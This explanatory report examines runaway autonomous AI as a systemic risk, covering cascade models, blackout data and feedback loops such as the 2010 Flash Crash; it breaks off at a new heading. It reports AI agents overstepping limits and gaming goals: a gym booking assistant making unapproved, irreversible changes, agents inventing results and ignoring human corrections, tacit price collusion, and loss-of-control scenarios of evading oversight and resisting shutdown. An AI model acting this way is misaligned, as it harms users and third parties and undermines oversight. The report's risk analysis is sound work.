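# Runaway autonomous AI as a systemic risk in networked systems

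## What systemic risk, shocks and runaway AI mean

"Runaway autonomous AI" refers to the fear that automated processes inside networked systems could start a failure, or worsen one that began elsewhere, and that the failure would spread faster than the people in charge could understand or stop it. Finance, cloud computing, electricity, transport and communications all run partly on software that acts without waiting for a person, and they depend on one another. For example, a bank needs a data centre, and the data centre needs power.

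The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a small version of the event. Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency wrote the guidance with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The scenario involves a group of AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some of the agents plan, some fetch information and some do the work. A minor flaw in how they hand tasks to one another makes them plan repeatedly, and each round adds messages and calls to other software until the computers run short of capacity. Parts of the system begin to fail. Agents fill the gaps with invented results, which other agents accept as true. While the system is weakened, one agent picks a malicious or badly configured outside tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the group. The agencies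 attribute the outcome to the connections between the agents and their freedom to act, rather than to any single bug.

That scenario is hypothetical, and it stays within one system of agents. To cause systemic harm, the system would have to operate somewhere that other organisations depend on, and its problems would have to spread to them. The agencies write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some are already in such places, but it is harder to tell how far problems would spread from there.

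### The working vocabulary

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole network fails because its parts depend on one another, as opposed to the failure of one part. One example is a blackout that spreads from line to line across a region. The term has been used longest in finance. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) quotes a classic financial definition by Kaufman and Scott, which adds that a sign of systemic risk is that most or all of the parts move together. The European Union's AI Act gives the term a different, legal meaning. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models (European Commission, *Article 3*). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that use the models.

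A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. On a foggy motorway, one crash blocks a lane, the cars behind run into the wreckage, and the growing pile-up becomes harder to avoid. Coupling is how strongly and how quickly a change in one part of a system affects another. When two cars travel five metres apart and the one in front brakes lightly, the driver behind has to brake at once, but at a hundred metres the driver behind may not need to react.

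The branching ratio is the average number of new failures or infections that each existing one directly causes. If everyone with a cold gives it to two other people, the ratio is two and the outbreak grows. If ten people with colds infect five others in total, the ratio is one half and the outbreak fades.

In a common-mode failure, many parts fail at once because they share a component, supplier or design, not because the failure spreads between them. For example, if all the lifts in a building run off one power supply and it cuts out, they all stop. This could look just like a cascade, but moving the lifts further apart would do nothing to prevent it, while adding a second power supply would help a great deal.

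Three more terms describe the role something plays in a breakdown. A shock is a sudden event that disrupts a system from outside or within, such as a household pipe bursting. A stressor is a slow pressure that weakens a system without itself breaking it, such as rust thinning the pipe over ten years. An amplifier enlarges a disturbance it did not start, such as a shutoff valve that has jammed open and lets a puddle become a flood. Software can play any of these roles. A trading program causes a shock if it sells a million shares by mistake, and acts as an amplifier if it sells because prices are already falling.

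A runaway process is one whose own output drives it beyond what its operators intended or can readily stop. For example, a microphone too close to its loudspeaker picks up the loudspeaker's sound, which comes out louder and is picked up again, until the loudspeaker howls.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, without a human approving each step. For example, an agent can book a dentist's appointment by looking up surgeries, checking the user's calendar and filling in the booking form. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents work towards goals their users have only partly specified, and that some create other agents to handle parts of the task. An agent with a partly specified goal may do something its user didn't intend.

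### Three meanings of "runaway"

People apply the word "runaway" to three different things, and it is easy to argue for one with evidence of another.

Runaway AI can mean a feedback process that no one directs. The Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, illustrates this with two pricing agents that belong to different organisations. One agent raises its price by a dollar, and the other does the same. Each observes that its rival matches price changes rather than undercutting them, and plans further increases. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they never exchange a message.

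The same study describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list, treating it as real, and asked a second agent to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that a real list had recently been corrupted, and the whole group stopped its work to try to recover it. The agents continued even though people repeatedly told them the list had never existed.

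Software that spreads itself is a separate case. A computer worm, which can be a very simple program, copies itself from one machine to the next, and each copy searches for more machines. This fits the strict definition of a runaway process because the copies it produces drive further copying.

People also use the word for an agent that pursues its task beyond its permissions. On 10 August 2026 ABC News reported on an AI assistant that was booking classes at an Australian gym. According to a notice issued the next day by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The directorate classes this behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent meets a goal as literally stated but defeats its purpose. Its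 earlier guidance gives an example closer to infrastructure, where an agent with the goal of keeping a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates because they force a restart.

The gym case is not a runaway process under the strict definition, because nothing in it feeds on itself. The agent took a wrong step, and the matter could have ended there. Such a step matters for systemic risk when it affects something many others rely on, or when a large number of agents take it at once. The agent incident of July 2026 also belongs in this category.

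These failures require neither superhuman intelligence nor hostile intent. A simple program can match a rival's price, and the gym assistant was trying to do what its user wanted. Attackers can also exploit the same weaknesses, as in the agencies' scenario with the malicious tool. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses "loss of control" for more extreme scenarios. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, these may arise if AI systems can evade oversight, execute long-term plans and resist shutdown, and experts disagree widely about how likely they are. The pricing loop is a concern even if such scenarios are far-fetched. The Gradient Institute considers none of the failures in its catalogue entirely new, but says agents make them faster and larger and leave people fewer chances to step in before they compound.

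### How the idea developed

The study of sudden, far-reaching breakdowns developed largely without reference to AI. The OECD (2011), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, examined the few dangers that begin suddenly and do severe damage over a wide area. *OECD, Future Global Shocks*, Marien's review of the resulting report, quotes its definition of a global shock: "a rapid onset event with severely disruptive consequences covering at least two continents". This definition excludes a blackout confined to one country, however severe, and a slow decline, however damaging.

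The OECD report drew on five case studies. The NZ Herald's *OECD's 5 threats to global economy* lists their subjects as pandemics, cyber attacks, financial crises, socio-economic unrest and geomagnetic storms, which are disturbances from solar eruptions that can knock out power grids. AI was not included. Cyber attacks were the closest subject to it, but according to Marien, many experts thought it highly unlikely that a single attack could become a global shock. The report considered a coincidence more plausible, either two cyber events at once or one that disrupted critical infrastructure during some other disaster. The OECD's reasoning about causes applies more closely to AI. It listed the interdependence of production and infrastructure and the concentration of systems in a few hubs among the drivers of future shocks, and both describe an economy in which many firms run their agents on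 models from a few suppliers.

A year later, the mathematician John Casti's book *X-Events* (2012) added intelligent machines to the list. According to Blogcritics' *Book Review*, one of the book's eleven extreme events is the creation of intelligent robots that eventually overthrow the human race. The reviewer considered this one of the less likely events but found a long failure of the internet or the power grid wholly realistic. AI thus entered the discussion as a takeover risk, separate from network collapse. The present concern combines AI with network collapse and does not require a takeover.

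Casti's explanation of why such events happen is more useful here than his discussion of robots. *X-Events and Social Processes* defines a system's complexity as the number of independent actions open to it at a given time. When one system can do far more than another it interacts with, as when banks can do far more than their regulators can answer, a "complexity gap" opens. Beyond some critical size, one or both systems crash. Casti compares the gap to a rubber band being stretched: the person pulling feels the tension rise but can't tell exactly when the band will snap. Close to that point any random push will snap it, which is why Casti thinks the particular trigger is unpredictable. To close the gap, either the banks must become simpler or the regulators more capable, and he expects neither to happen voluntarily. Spiegel (2012), in *Book Review*, connects the theory to the law of requisite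 variety, a principle from the study of control systems that a regulator needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances it has to counter.

The complexity gap is a weak measure. Casti's essay gives no method for counting a bank's independent actions and no figure for the critical size. In his discussion of the Fukushima nuclear accident, the "complexity" of the tsunami is its magnitude, and the complexity of the defences is the height of a wall and the location of the generators. The concept still describes automated systems fairly well, because each new tool a company gives its agents widens what they can do, while the number of people watching them may not change.

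In *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, a 2013 article in *Nature*, Helbing emphasized the connections between components. He defined systemic risk as the risk of interdependent failures in a network of N components. A local failure can in principle do unlimited damage as N grows. He called the risks "hyper-risks" when different kinds of network, such as energy, finance and communications, depend on one another. Strong coupling makes changes fast, sometimes too fast for people to react or even to learn how the system behaves. A growing cascade also uses up the resources needed for recovery, so he argued for stopping it at the very start, when the damage may not yet look threatening.

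Helbing argues that a system can fail with no outside shock, even when everyone in it behaves properly. In a tightly packed crowd, for example, accidental pressure passes from body to body and adds up until the forces throw people about in waves. Some stumble and others fall over them. This can happen without anyone pushing on purpose, and more considerate behaviour would not prevent it, because above a critical density small movements grow by themselves. Helbing saw the same pattern in the 2008 financial crisis, when, according to the British Academy, everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly. The Gradient Institute starts from the equivalent premise for AI, that a system of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe.

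Helbing also warned that trends such as denser networks and thinner safety margins may push human-made systems into instability, which he described as a state where things get out of control sooner or later. It is close to true by definition that unstable systems eventually get out of control, but this does not show which real networks are unstable. The crowd example cannot show whether a power grid or a stock exchange is unstable either.

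The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2018* (2018) brought the two strands together. One of its ten "future shocks", which the Forum offered as food for thought and not as predictions, was "AI weeds", low-level algorithms that slowly choke the internet. Joelle Jenny, the former diplomat who contributed the scenario, explained its mechanism in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. It begins with useful programs that tidy up computer systems and speed the flow of data. Their makers let them work across many systems, then let them hide so that antivirus software won't interfere with them, and then let them copy themselves and rewrite parts of their own code. Programs that copy themselves with variations will evolve, even if no one intends any harm, and the versions that persist are the ones that are good at occupying memory and bandwidth.

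The argument is weakest where Jenny presents several of these steps as inevitable. Each is a decision by a developer, who can decline to give a maintenance program the ability to hide or multiply. The scenario also fits poorly under the heading the Forum printed it under. Jenny emphasizes slow, steady erosion, so the weeds are a stressor in the terms used here and would not meet the OECD's requirement of rapid onset. They could still worsen a sudden failure that began elsewhere, because a network whose spare capacity is already taken up by weeds has less room to absorb it.

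## How one failure spreads through a network

A failure can spread in several ways. One broken part may directly break another, or a part may stop working because too many of its neighbours have. The surviving parts may have to carry more load than they can bear. If two networks depend on each other, a failure in one may spread to the other. Researchers have built a simple mathematical model of each case. Most of the evidence for testing these models comes from electricity grids, where utilities record the time of every line outage. Much of this evidence comes from the work of the electrical engineer Ian Dobson and his collaborators.

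### Branching

The simplest model ignores the network's layout and only counts failures. With the branching ratio written as λ (lambda), one failure leads on average to λ failures in the next round, λ² in the round after that, and so on. If λ is below 1, the average total, counting the first failure, is

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

If each failure causes λ further failures on average, the average cascade totals 2 failures when λ is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore adds 90 failures, while the much larger increase from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 8. When λ is above 1, a cascade can still die out by chance, but it can also grow until nothing is left to fail.

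The average hides how unequal the cascades are. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, give an approximate formula for the chance that a cascade ends with exactly r failures, where r is well above 1. The chance is proportional to

r^(−1.5) × e^(−r/r₀), with r₀ = 1/(λ − 1 − ln λ)

e is the constant 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For cascades smaller than r₀, the first factor mostly determines the probability, which falls slowly with size. A cascade four times as large is one-eighth as likely. Beyond r₀, the second factor soon makes the probability of larger cascades negligible.

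| λ | Average total failures | r₀ | Cascades that end with the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 187 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 19,900 | 37% |

The last column assumes that the number of failures each one causes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent chance events. As λ approaches 1, the probability of a cascade declines slowly with its size over a wider range of sizes, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. When λ is 0.99, more than a third of first failures cause no others, and a few enormous cascades account for most of the average of 100 failures per cascade. Someone who had watched only a dozen failures in such a network could therefore easily think it safe.

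*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) measured λ, the average number of outages that each outage leads to in the next stage of a cascade. It used ten years of records from a North American utility, covering 8,864 automatic outages of transmission lines. Successive outages less than an hour apart counted as part of the same cascade, and those more than a minute apart counted as separate stages within it. Most outages led to no others. Overall λ was 0.29, so each initial outage led to an average total of about 1.4 outages, including itself. But λ rose as cascades continued, from 0.18 at the first step to 0.38 at the second and 0.52 at the third. It levelled off at roughly 0.75, a rate at which each outage leads to an average total of four.

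When Dobson and Carreras let λ rise in this way, the model closely reproduced how often cascades of each size had occurred. This match gives the model only limited support, because they had estimated λ from the same records. Their method also infers cause from timing alone, so if one storm brings down three lines separately, a few minutes apart, it treats the first outage as the cause of the others. The model does not predict which line will fail next, and it accounts for operators only through any effect they have on λ.

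### Thresholds

A part can often survive the loss of one neighbour but not of several. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) gave every part a threshold φ (phi), the fraction of its neighbours that must fail before it fails too. A part has k neighbours, and z is the average of k across the network. Watts connected the parts at random, made one fail and observed what happened.

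Suppose a part fails once the fraction of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold, φ, of 0.18. A part with five neighbours fails as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent. A part with six neighbours survives the first failure, because one in six is about 17 per cent, and fails only when a second neighbour fails. Watts calls a part "vulnerable" if a single failed neighbour can bring it down, which is the case when its number of neighbours, k, is no greater than 1/φ. One failure can set off a very large cascade only if the vulnerable parts form a connected cluster that extends across the network.

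This condition is a branching ratio in another form. Starting from a failed part, follow a link to one of its neighbours. If the neighbour is vulnerable, it fails too and exposes its other k − 1 neighbours. The average number of parts newly exposed for each one already exposed is

λ = (1/z) × the sum of k(k − 1)p_k, over every k up to 1/φ

where p_k is the share of parts with k neighbours. The extra factor k is there because a link is more likely to lead to a part that has many links. With φ at 0.18, λ is 0.50 when parts average half a link each (z = 0.5), 1.94 when they average three links, and 0.34 when they average eight.

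Adding links can either help failures spread or hinder them. In a sparse network, failures run out of neighbours to reach, so new links open new routes. In a dense network, each neighbour is a smaller share of a part's total, so a single failed neighbour is no longer enough to bring the part down. In Watts's simulations, large cascades occurred when parts had an average of between about 1 and 6 links. In a simple epidemic, by contrast, extra contacts only help the infection spread. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), an infection spreads widely once its rate of spread exceeds one divided by the average number of contacts.

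At the dense end of that range, a long record of harmless faults is weak evidence of safety. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 parts with z at 6.14. The cascade stayed small in 999 trials and took down practically the whole network in the other. Nothing about the first failure in that trial set it apart in advance. Once a cascade has spread through the vulnerable parts, the sturdier ones each have several failed neighbours, so they fail too.

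Watts meant the model to apply to people's choices, such as whether to adopt a new technology that others are using, as much as to machines. In the model, failed parts never recover and nobody intervenes, and Watts acknowledged that most real networks are not linked at random. A more basic problem for power grids is that failures don't mainly pass between neighbours. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2015), in *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network*, mapped 14 years of outages on a utility's network. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent never got past the first stage. In those that did, 17 per cent of the steps went to a neighbouring line, 23 per cent were the same line failing again, and the other 60 per cent went to lines further away. Half of all steps covered more than 100 miles. The threshold model may still suit networks where parts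 do respond to the state of their neighbours, such as firms that watch what other firms do.

### Shifting load

Failures can jump because the work that a failed part was doing has to go somewhere else. In the model by Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of something, such as data or energy, along the shortest path between them. The load L of a node is the number of these paths that pass through it. Its capacity C is

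C = (1 + α) × L

where L is the load in normal operation and α (alpha) is the tolerance, or spare capacity as a share of normal load. When a node fails, traffic takes the next shortest paths. Any node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails too, and the traffic moves again.

As a small example, five towns, A, B, C, D and E, form a ring, and each pair exchanges one lorry a day. Lorries between neighbouring towns travel directly, and the other five pairs each send their lorry through one town in between, so every town has one lorry passing through. If E closes, the remaining towns form a chain, A–B–C–D. The lorry between A and C still passes through B, and the lorry between B and D still passes through C, but the lorry between A and D, which used to go through E, now passes through both B and C. The through-traffic at B and at C doubles from one lorry to two, even though the total across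 all towns falls from five to four.

If α is 0.5, each town can handle 1.5 lorries, so B and C both fail, and A and D are cut off. If α is 1, each town can handle two lorries and the cascade never starts. Spare capacity is therefore a safeguard, though Motter and Lai point out that cost limits how much a network can have.

In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes, a few hubs had very many links and each node could carry 20% more than its normal load. Removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others, while removing a node at random usually did little. Networks in which every node had exactly three links suffered no cascades, even when nodes had only 5% spare capacity. In a simulation based on a map of the western United States power grid, with 4,941 nodes, losing a single heavily loaded node left less than half of the network connected, even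 when every node could carry twice its normal load.

These results assume that no one intervenes after the first failure. Motter later showed in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks* that switching off selected nodes and links right after that failure makes the simulated cascade much smaller. The results also assume that flow takes the shortest path, whereas electricity divides among all available routes according to physical laws, so the loss of one line can overload another far away and leave a neighbouring line with no current.

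Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how well a power grid's layout alone predicts the size of blackouts. They simulated failures in 40 areas of the eastern US grid and compared the share of generators that an average point on the grid could no longer reach with the blackout size from a model of power flow. The two measures agreed on broad trends, such as the greater danger of losing the busiest nodes. For individual failures the correlation was only 0.48, and for random failures it was 0.21. Many disturbances that cut off less than a tenth of the generators by the layout measure still caused very large blackouts in the power-flow model.

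Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues reached a conclusion more favorable to the simple model in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020). They ran Motter and Lai's rules alongside a power-flow model and found that both produced a similar spread of blackout sizes. The two studies are compatible because a simple model can show reasonably well how often large and small blackouts occur, yet still be a poor guide to what the loss of one particular substation would do.

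Kornbluth and colleagues also found that blackouts were much larger when overloaded lines failed all at once than when they failed one at a time. In one set of simulations, every line had enough capacity to survive the loss of any single other line, the usual engineering standard. A typical large blackout took out about 40 per cent of the lines when all overloaded lines failed at once, but 6 per cent when only the most overloaded line failed and the current settled before the next failure. Real lines are closer to the second case, because an overloaded line takes time to heat up and sag into the trees, and another failure may relieve it in the meantime. Software that disconnects everything over its limit at once would be closer to the first.

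### Networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models this with two networks, A and B, that have the same number of nodes. Each node in A is paired with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

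Let p be the fraction of nodes that survive the initial damage and z the average number of links per node within each network. For networks with random links, the critical values of p, below which no large working cluster remains, are

one network alone: p = 1/z
two interdependent networks: p = 2.4554/z

If nodes average four links, a single network can lose up to 75 per cent of its nodes before it falls apart completely, while a pair of interdependent networks collapses after losing 39 per cent.

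The collapse is also sudden. In the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, again with four links per node, a small difference in the initial damage determines whether the networks survive. If 62 per cent of the nodes survive that damage, failures pass back and forth for a while and then stop, with 37 per cent of all nodes still working. If 60 per cent survive, network A breaks up and its main cluster holds 53 per cent of the nodes. A network on its own would stay at that level, but B loses the nodes whose partners in A failed, breaks up in turn and falls to 43 per cent. This cuts A to 39 per cent, then B to 36 and A to 34. The losses slow to between one and two percentage points per round for several rounds, then grow again, and the last large cluster disappears in the fifteenth round.

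As damage to a single network increases, its main cluster shrinks continuously to nothing, without the abrupt drop seen in interdependent pairs, according to the review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020). Hubs, the few nodes with very many links, help hold a single network together when nodes fail at random. They lose some of this value in an interdependent pair, because a hub may rely on a partner with hardly any links of its own and fails when that partner does.

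This is the most alarming of the models, and it rests on severe assumptions. Every node depends completely on one partner, with no battery, second supplier or manual control, whereas a real power station cut off from the main grid might still supply the town next to it. The model also ignores geography by pairing nodes at random, and it leaves out operators. Buldyrev and colleagues found that their equations matched simulated random networks very well, but they did not check them against recorded failures. The model gives good reason to look for mutual dependence between networks, but its figure of 39 per cent is not an estimate for any real pair.

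### How the models compare with real blackouts

The best-known match between models and records is in the sizes of blackouts. North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998 approximately follow a power law, in which the chance of a blackout of a given size is proportional to that size raised to a negative exponent. In a 2007 overview, Dobson and colleagues collected exponents between −1.3 and −2.0 from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. The branching model gives −1.5 when λ, the average number of further failures each failure causes, is 1. Several more detailed grid simulations give −1.5 or −1.6 near their critical points.

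An exponent in this range makes large blackouts important. If the cost of a blackout is proportional to its size, then with any exponent between −1 and −2, blackouts of 200 to 400 units cost more in total than those of 100 to 200, although there are fewer of them. If failures were independent, the probability of a blackout would fall much faster with size, and large blackouts would add little to the total cost.

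Dobson and colleagues suggest that power grids drift towards the critical point on their own. Growing demand and companies' efforts to get more out of existing lines reduce the safety margin, then blackouts prompt upgrades that restore some of it. In their simulations, these opposing pressures bring a grid close to the critical point, but that doesn't prove the same happens in real grids. Kornbluth and colleagues think a simpler compromise is more likely, in which companies spend enough to avoid the largest disasters and accept the smaller blackouts.

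A power law in outage data doesn't prove that failures cascaded, because other processes produce power laws too. In *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023) list several rival explanations, including how engineers allocate limited protective resources and the power-law distribution of city sizes. They conclude that nobody has yet given a full account. Their data excluded large blackouts and covered only failures of individual components, such as a generator or a line. Heavy tails appeared even there, and a long repair can produce an extreme value without any cascade.

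Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, studied five US utilities that deliver power to homes and businesses, where extreme weather causes the largest blackouts. At one utility, the costliest tenth of blackouts started at $1.05 per customer served, and the costliest in six years came to $5,063 per customer. Costs vary so widely that no large blackout is typical, and the average cost of one is practically impossible to estimate from the available records, which also don't contain the worst case. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) recommends extending the observed trend to blackouts larger than any seen so far, but acknowledges considerable uncertainty.

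Failures in real grids are far more likely to stop early than those in a critical branching process. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, studied outages within a single minute, when automatic devices disconnect lines to protect them. In both of the US grids they studied, 93 per cent of these events involved one line. Larger groups were rare, but more common than an exponential decline would predict. The devices usually contain a fault, but they can also help spread it, because the current from each line they disconnect shifts to other lines.

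The models explain well why most failures stay small while a few become enormous. They are much worse at predicting where a particular cascade will go, and the interdependent model has the least support from real events. The evidence comes mostly from power lines, and the studies of cascade steps rely heavily on a few North American utilities. Estimating λ for cloud computing or for groups of AI agents would require comparable records from those systems.

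### The trigger and the condition of the network

In the branching model, the average total number of failures is the number of initial failures divided by 1 − λ. Ten initial failures lead to a total of 20 on average when λ is 0.5, but a single initial failure leads to an average total of 100 when λ is 0.99.

Load has the same effect in a model that Dobson and colleagues describe. The model has 1,000 identical components, each of which fails when its load exceeds 1. The initial loads vary at random between some minimum and 1. The trigger adds 0.0004 to the load on every component, and each failure adds another 0.0004 to all the others. When the average initial load is 0.6, λ is 0.5 and large cascades are very unlikely. At 0.8, λ reaches 1 and the heavy tail appears. At 0.9, λ is 2, and the same trigger has an 80 per cent chance of making all 1,000 components fail.

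Records from a real grid suggest the same. *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data* (Dobson, 2018) defines a large cascade as one with ten or more stages, and uses a curve fitted to 14 years of outages to estimate how often cascades become that large. The estimate was 1.0 per cent for cascades that began in the afternoon and evening peak hours, and 0.4 per cent for those that began at other times. It was 3.7 per cent during storms and 0.4 per cent without them. The storm comparison is harder to interpret because a storm both weakens the grid and keeps knocking down more lines. The peak-hours comparison is easier to interpret, though the difference is smaller.

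The size and location of the trigger both still matter, but size alone is a poor predictor of how far a failure will spread. Motter and Lai removed one node each time, and whether the network survived depended largely on how much traffic that node had been carrying. An AI agent that wrongly shuts down one server might cause no trouble on a quiet night but a widespread failure on a busy afternoon, so an explanation of an event such as the Microsoft outage of November 2026 is incomplete if it covers only the first fault. Automated systems push λ closer to 1 before any fault occurs if they use up spare capacity, as the AI weeds do, or make more services depend on one another.

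## Feedback loops between automated systems

Automated systems can drive one another out of control even when each works as its designers intended. Suppose two online bookshops let software set their prices. The first shop has better reviews, so its program charges 25 per cent more than the second shop. The second shop's program undercuts the first by 1 per cent. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they multiply the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, every time both programs update. A $20 book costs about $168 after ten rounds and about $850,000 after fifty.

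### Gain and delay

The simplest description of such a loop is

x(t+1) = g × x(t)

where x(t) is the size of a disturbance at step t and g is the gain, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplies it. With a gain of 1.1, a disturbance grows about 117-fold in 50 steps. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to about half of one per cent of its original size. The gain does for a quantity such as a price what the branching ratio does for a count of failures, and for both the dividing line is 1. When a loop runs through several systems, its gain is the product of their separate gains, so an engineer who tests each program alone can miss an unstable loop. In practice the growth stops when something runs out, such as buyers, memory or money.

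Feedback can amplify a disturbance or oppose it. *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) gives an example of each from financial markets. Market makers buy when others want to sell and sell when others want to buy, which steadies prices (negative feedback). Momentum traders buy what is rising and sell what is falling, which pushes prices further in the same direction (positive feedback).

Delay can make negative feedback unstable. Suppose a cooling program in a data centre corrects 80 per cent of the temperature error it reads each minute. A room that is 1 degree too warm is 0.2 degrees too warm after one minute and 0.04 after two. If the reading is two minutes old, however, the program goes on cooling after the room has reached the right temperature. The room swings to 1.6 degrees too cold, then 2.2 too warm, then 3.2 too cold. In general,

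x(t+1) = x(t) − k × x(t−d)

where k is the share of the error that the program corrects at each step and d is the age of the reading. The error dies away only if k is below 2 when the reading is current, below 1 when it is one step old and below 0.62 when it is two steps old. The older the information, the gentler the correction has to be.

The people who might step in also take time to react. A loop that runs once a day takes about seven weeks to run 50 times, but one that runs every millisecond takes a twentieth of a second.

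### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, its largest fall within a day up to then. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US derivatives and securities regulators, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined confidential records of every trade in the E-mini, a futures contract worth about $50,000 at the time that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

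At 2:32 pm New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings. Mother Jones (2010) identified the company as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas. Prices were already unusually volatile, and there were fewer orders than usual. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company could have sold the contracts as a single block or had a person manage the sale, but it used a program. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

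At first other traders absorbed the selling, including high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very rapidly and rarely hold positions for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders were selling too, and the combined pressure pushed the E-mini down by about 3 per cent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

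In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent since 2:32.

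An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter and cancel orders, but no trades took place until an auction had set a new opening price. Prices soon steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. Some investors had placed stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, and these took effect when few buyers were left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

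The loop probably ran through the selling program's volume rule, which set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) describes how the rapid trading looked like a healthy supply of buyers and made large sell orders execute faster. During the crash, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so the program's sales target rose in proportion. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands m times within a minute, counting the first sale. For each of those contracts, the program then sells another 0.09 × m in the next minute, so the loop's gain is 0.09 × m. If m is 5, the gain is 0.45 and the extra selling fades. If m is 12, the gain is 1.08 and the extra selling grows. These values are illustrations, not measurements from that afternoon.

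Most other traders had stopped automatically because the sudden price change breached their risk limits. Each stop protected one firm but left the market with fewer buyers.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' account begins with the selling program. While investigating, they highlighted one firm that carried out only sell orders between 2:32 and 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Nanex, a market-data company, pointed instead to a flood of price quotes and delays in the New York Stock Exchange's quotation system, combined with the E-mini sales and bad news from Greece, as *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) recounts. Nanex also argued that the large seller never placed orders that would execute immediately. But according to a later version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found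 that half of the sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best price available.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) mentions another explanation, that the trader Navinder Sarao triggered the crash by "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao made $900,000 that day.

These explanations are partly compatible, because one trader may have weakened the market before another's order set off the crash. In *Crash Cart* (2010), Chilton, a commissioner at the derivatives regulator, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

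The high-frequency traders' role in the crash matters most for feedback. In a 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it. Their 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped further.

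The later version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues compared high-frequency traders' activity second by second with the previous three days. It found that their purchases and sales followed price changes in the same way when prices fell as they had before. This suggests that the fall did not require a malfunction. In a calm market, high-frequency trading slightly speeds up price changes that soon reverse, but the same behaviour makes a one-way fall worse. The comparison can't prove cause, because trades and prices affect each other. In simulations described in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, reducing either the number of high-frequency traders or the size of the sell order made the fall much smaller, which supports the explanation that both contributed.

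The crash was fast and widespread but brief. According to the 2014 revision, such events temporarily shake some traders' confidence but probably do little to impair the market's basic functions.

### Ultrafast price events

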